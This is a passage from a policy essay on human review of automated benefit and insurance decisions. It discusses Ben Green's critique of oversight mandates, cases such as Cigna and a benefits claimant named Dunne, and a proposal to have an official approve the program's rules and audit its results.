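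These laws may have their main effect by making refusals cost more. The sums for Cigna's nerve test suggest that an insurer that must have a doctor read each file will probably pay cheap claims instead of refusing them. Some of those claims will be for tests that do no good, and paying them eventually raises premiums. An insurer could try to avoid the doctor's review by describing refusals as coding or coverage decisions instead of medical ones. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which federal law governs.

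### Green's case against oversight mandates

The remedies so far assume that requiring human review is a good idea and that the difficulty lies in doing it well. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government, and argues as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can recognize an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
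2. The research shows that people mostly can't. They follow bad advice, override good advice and bring in biases of their own.
3. The policies therefore don't provide the protection they promise.
4. They still do harm, because an agency can answer any objection to a faulty or contested algorithm by pointing to the human who makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

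Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public, or a body answerable to it, would then review the justification and could reject it. He calls this a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight.

The fourth step is the most original, and Dunne's case shows why it is persuasive. If the agency had proposed a program that refuses benefits without opening attachments, somebody would probably have objected. Adding that Tom Pell signs every refusal makes the same program sound safe. Gaube and colleagues, who are much more hopeful about oversight than Green, also warn that poor designs create an illusion of control by giving people the responsibility to prevent harm without the power to do so.

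Critics can reply that the second step is too sweeping. The Allegheny workers corrected many wrong scores, and MASAI's radiologists did better with a program than without one. But both groups had good information and time to use it, and we know they did well only because researchers measured their performance. These cases therefore weaken the argument for Green's pessimism and support his demand for evidence.

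A more practical worry is that legislators might adopt only half of his proposal, dropping human reviewers because they are ineffective but never introducing the public scrutiny that was supposed to come first. Michigan's record with unreviewed fraud accusations suggests that even poor review can be worth keeping until something better replaces it.

Approval in advance also can't do everything a reviewer does. Allegheny County discovered the technical fault in its scores only after the tool was in use, and no committee could have known that Dunne was in hospital the week her claim was due. The committee may also become a rubber stamp itself, since it would depend on evidence the agency had prepared. But it would at least have more time than Pell's 101 seconds, because a body that examines ten systems a year can spend weeks on each.

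These replies suggest doing both, with the institution's case first. Johann Laux proposes something similar for the EU's AI Act. He argues that democratic institutions should be built on distrust, so someone should also check the overseers.

### Approving the rule and auditing the results

If an agency can't show that its reviewers catch errors, it could stop claiming that they review each case. A named official would test the program's rules on past claims and approve them, and the program would then decide alone. Cigna could have openly used its list of codes this way.

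At Dunne's agency, the letter would say that a program had refused her claim because her employer reported that she had resigned, that nobody had read her file, and that she could send proof of the closure or ask for a person to decide. Every month, auditors with the authority to phone employers would recheck a random sample of decisions and publish the error rate. If they found that the program ignored attachments, the agency would have to reopen every refusal with an attachment, not just those in the sample.

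The agency would save a lot of labour. Pell and his colleague work about 3,500 hours a year between them on 125,000 claims. A full check, including the phone call, takes nearly 12 minutes, so auditing 2,000 claims would take about 390 hours. If 5% of decisions were wrong, the agency could estimate that error rate from the sample to within about one percentage point. It could use the remaining 3,100 hours to give 3,100 people an hour each with someone who could change the decision.

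This arrangement also brings formal authority closer to real authority. Whoever decided that the program could skip attachments would have to sign for that choice, instead of Pell signing for its consequences. Reviewers might prefer it too, as graders in workshops run by Faas and colleagues came to prefer selective checking.

This would harm claimants who never respond. A random audit finds a general fault, but it will almost never find the single wrong refusal on Dunne's file, and the offer of an hour with a person does not help someone who doesn't open her post, as in Michigan. An agency could reduce the harm by telephoning people before it refuses them, or by letting the program approve claims alone but never refuse them. The second option brings back the reviewer for refusals only, and the agency then has to show that the reviewer reads the files.

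An agency might also ignore the audit's results. Someone outside the agency should choose the sample, and the rules should set in advance the error rate at which the program must stop. Even with those safeguards, the law may not permit the arrangement. A European agency would need to qualify for one of the exceptions to Article 22 of the GDPR, and an insurer in California or Arizona couldn't refuse care as medically unnecessary this way.
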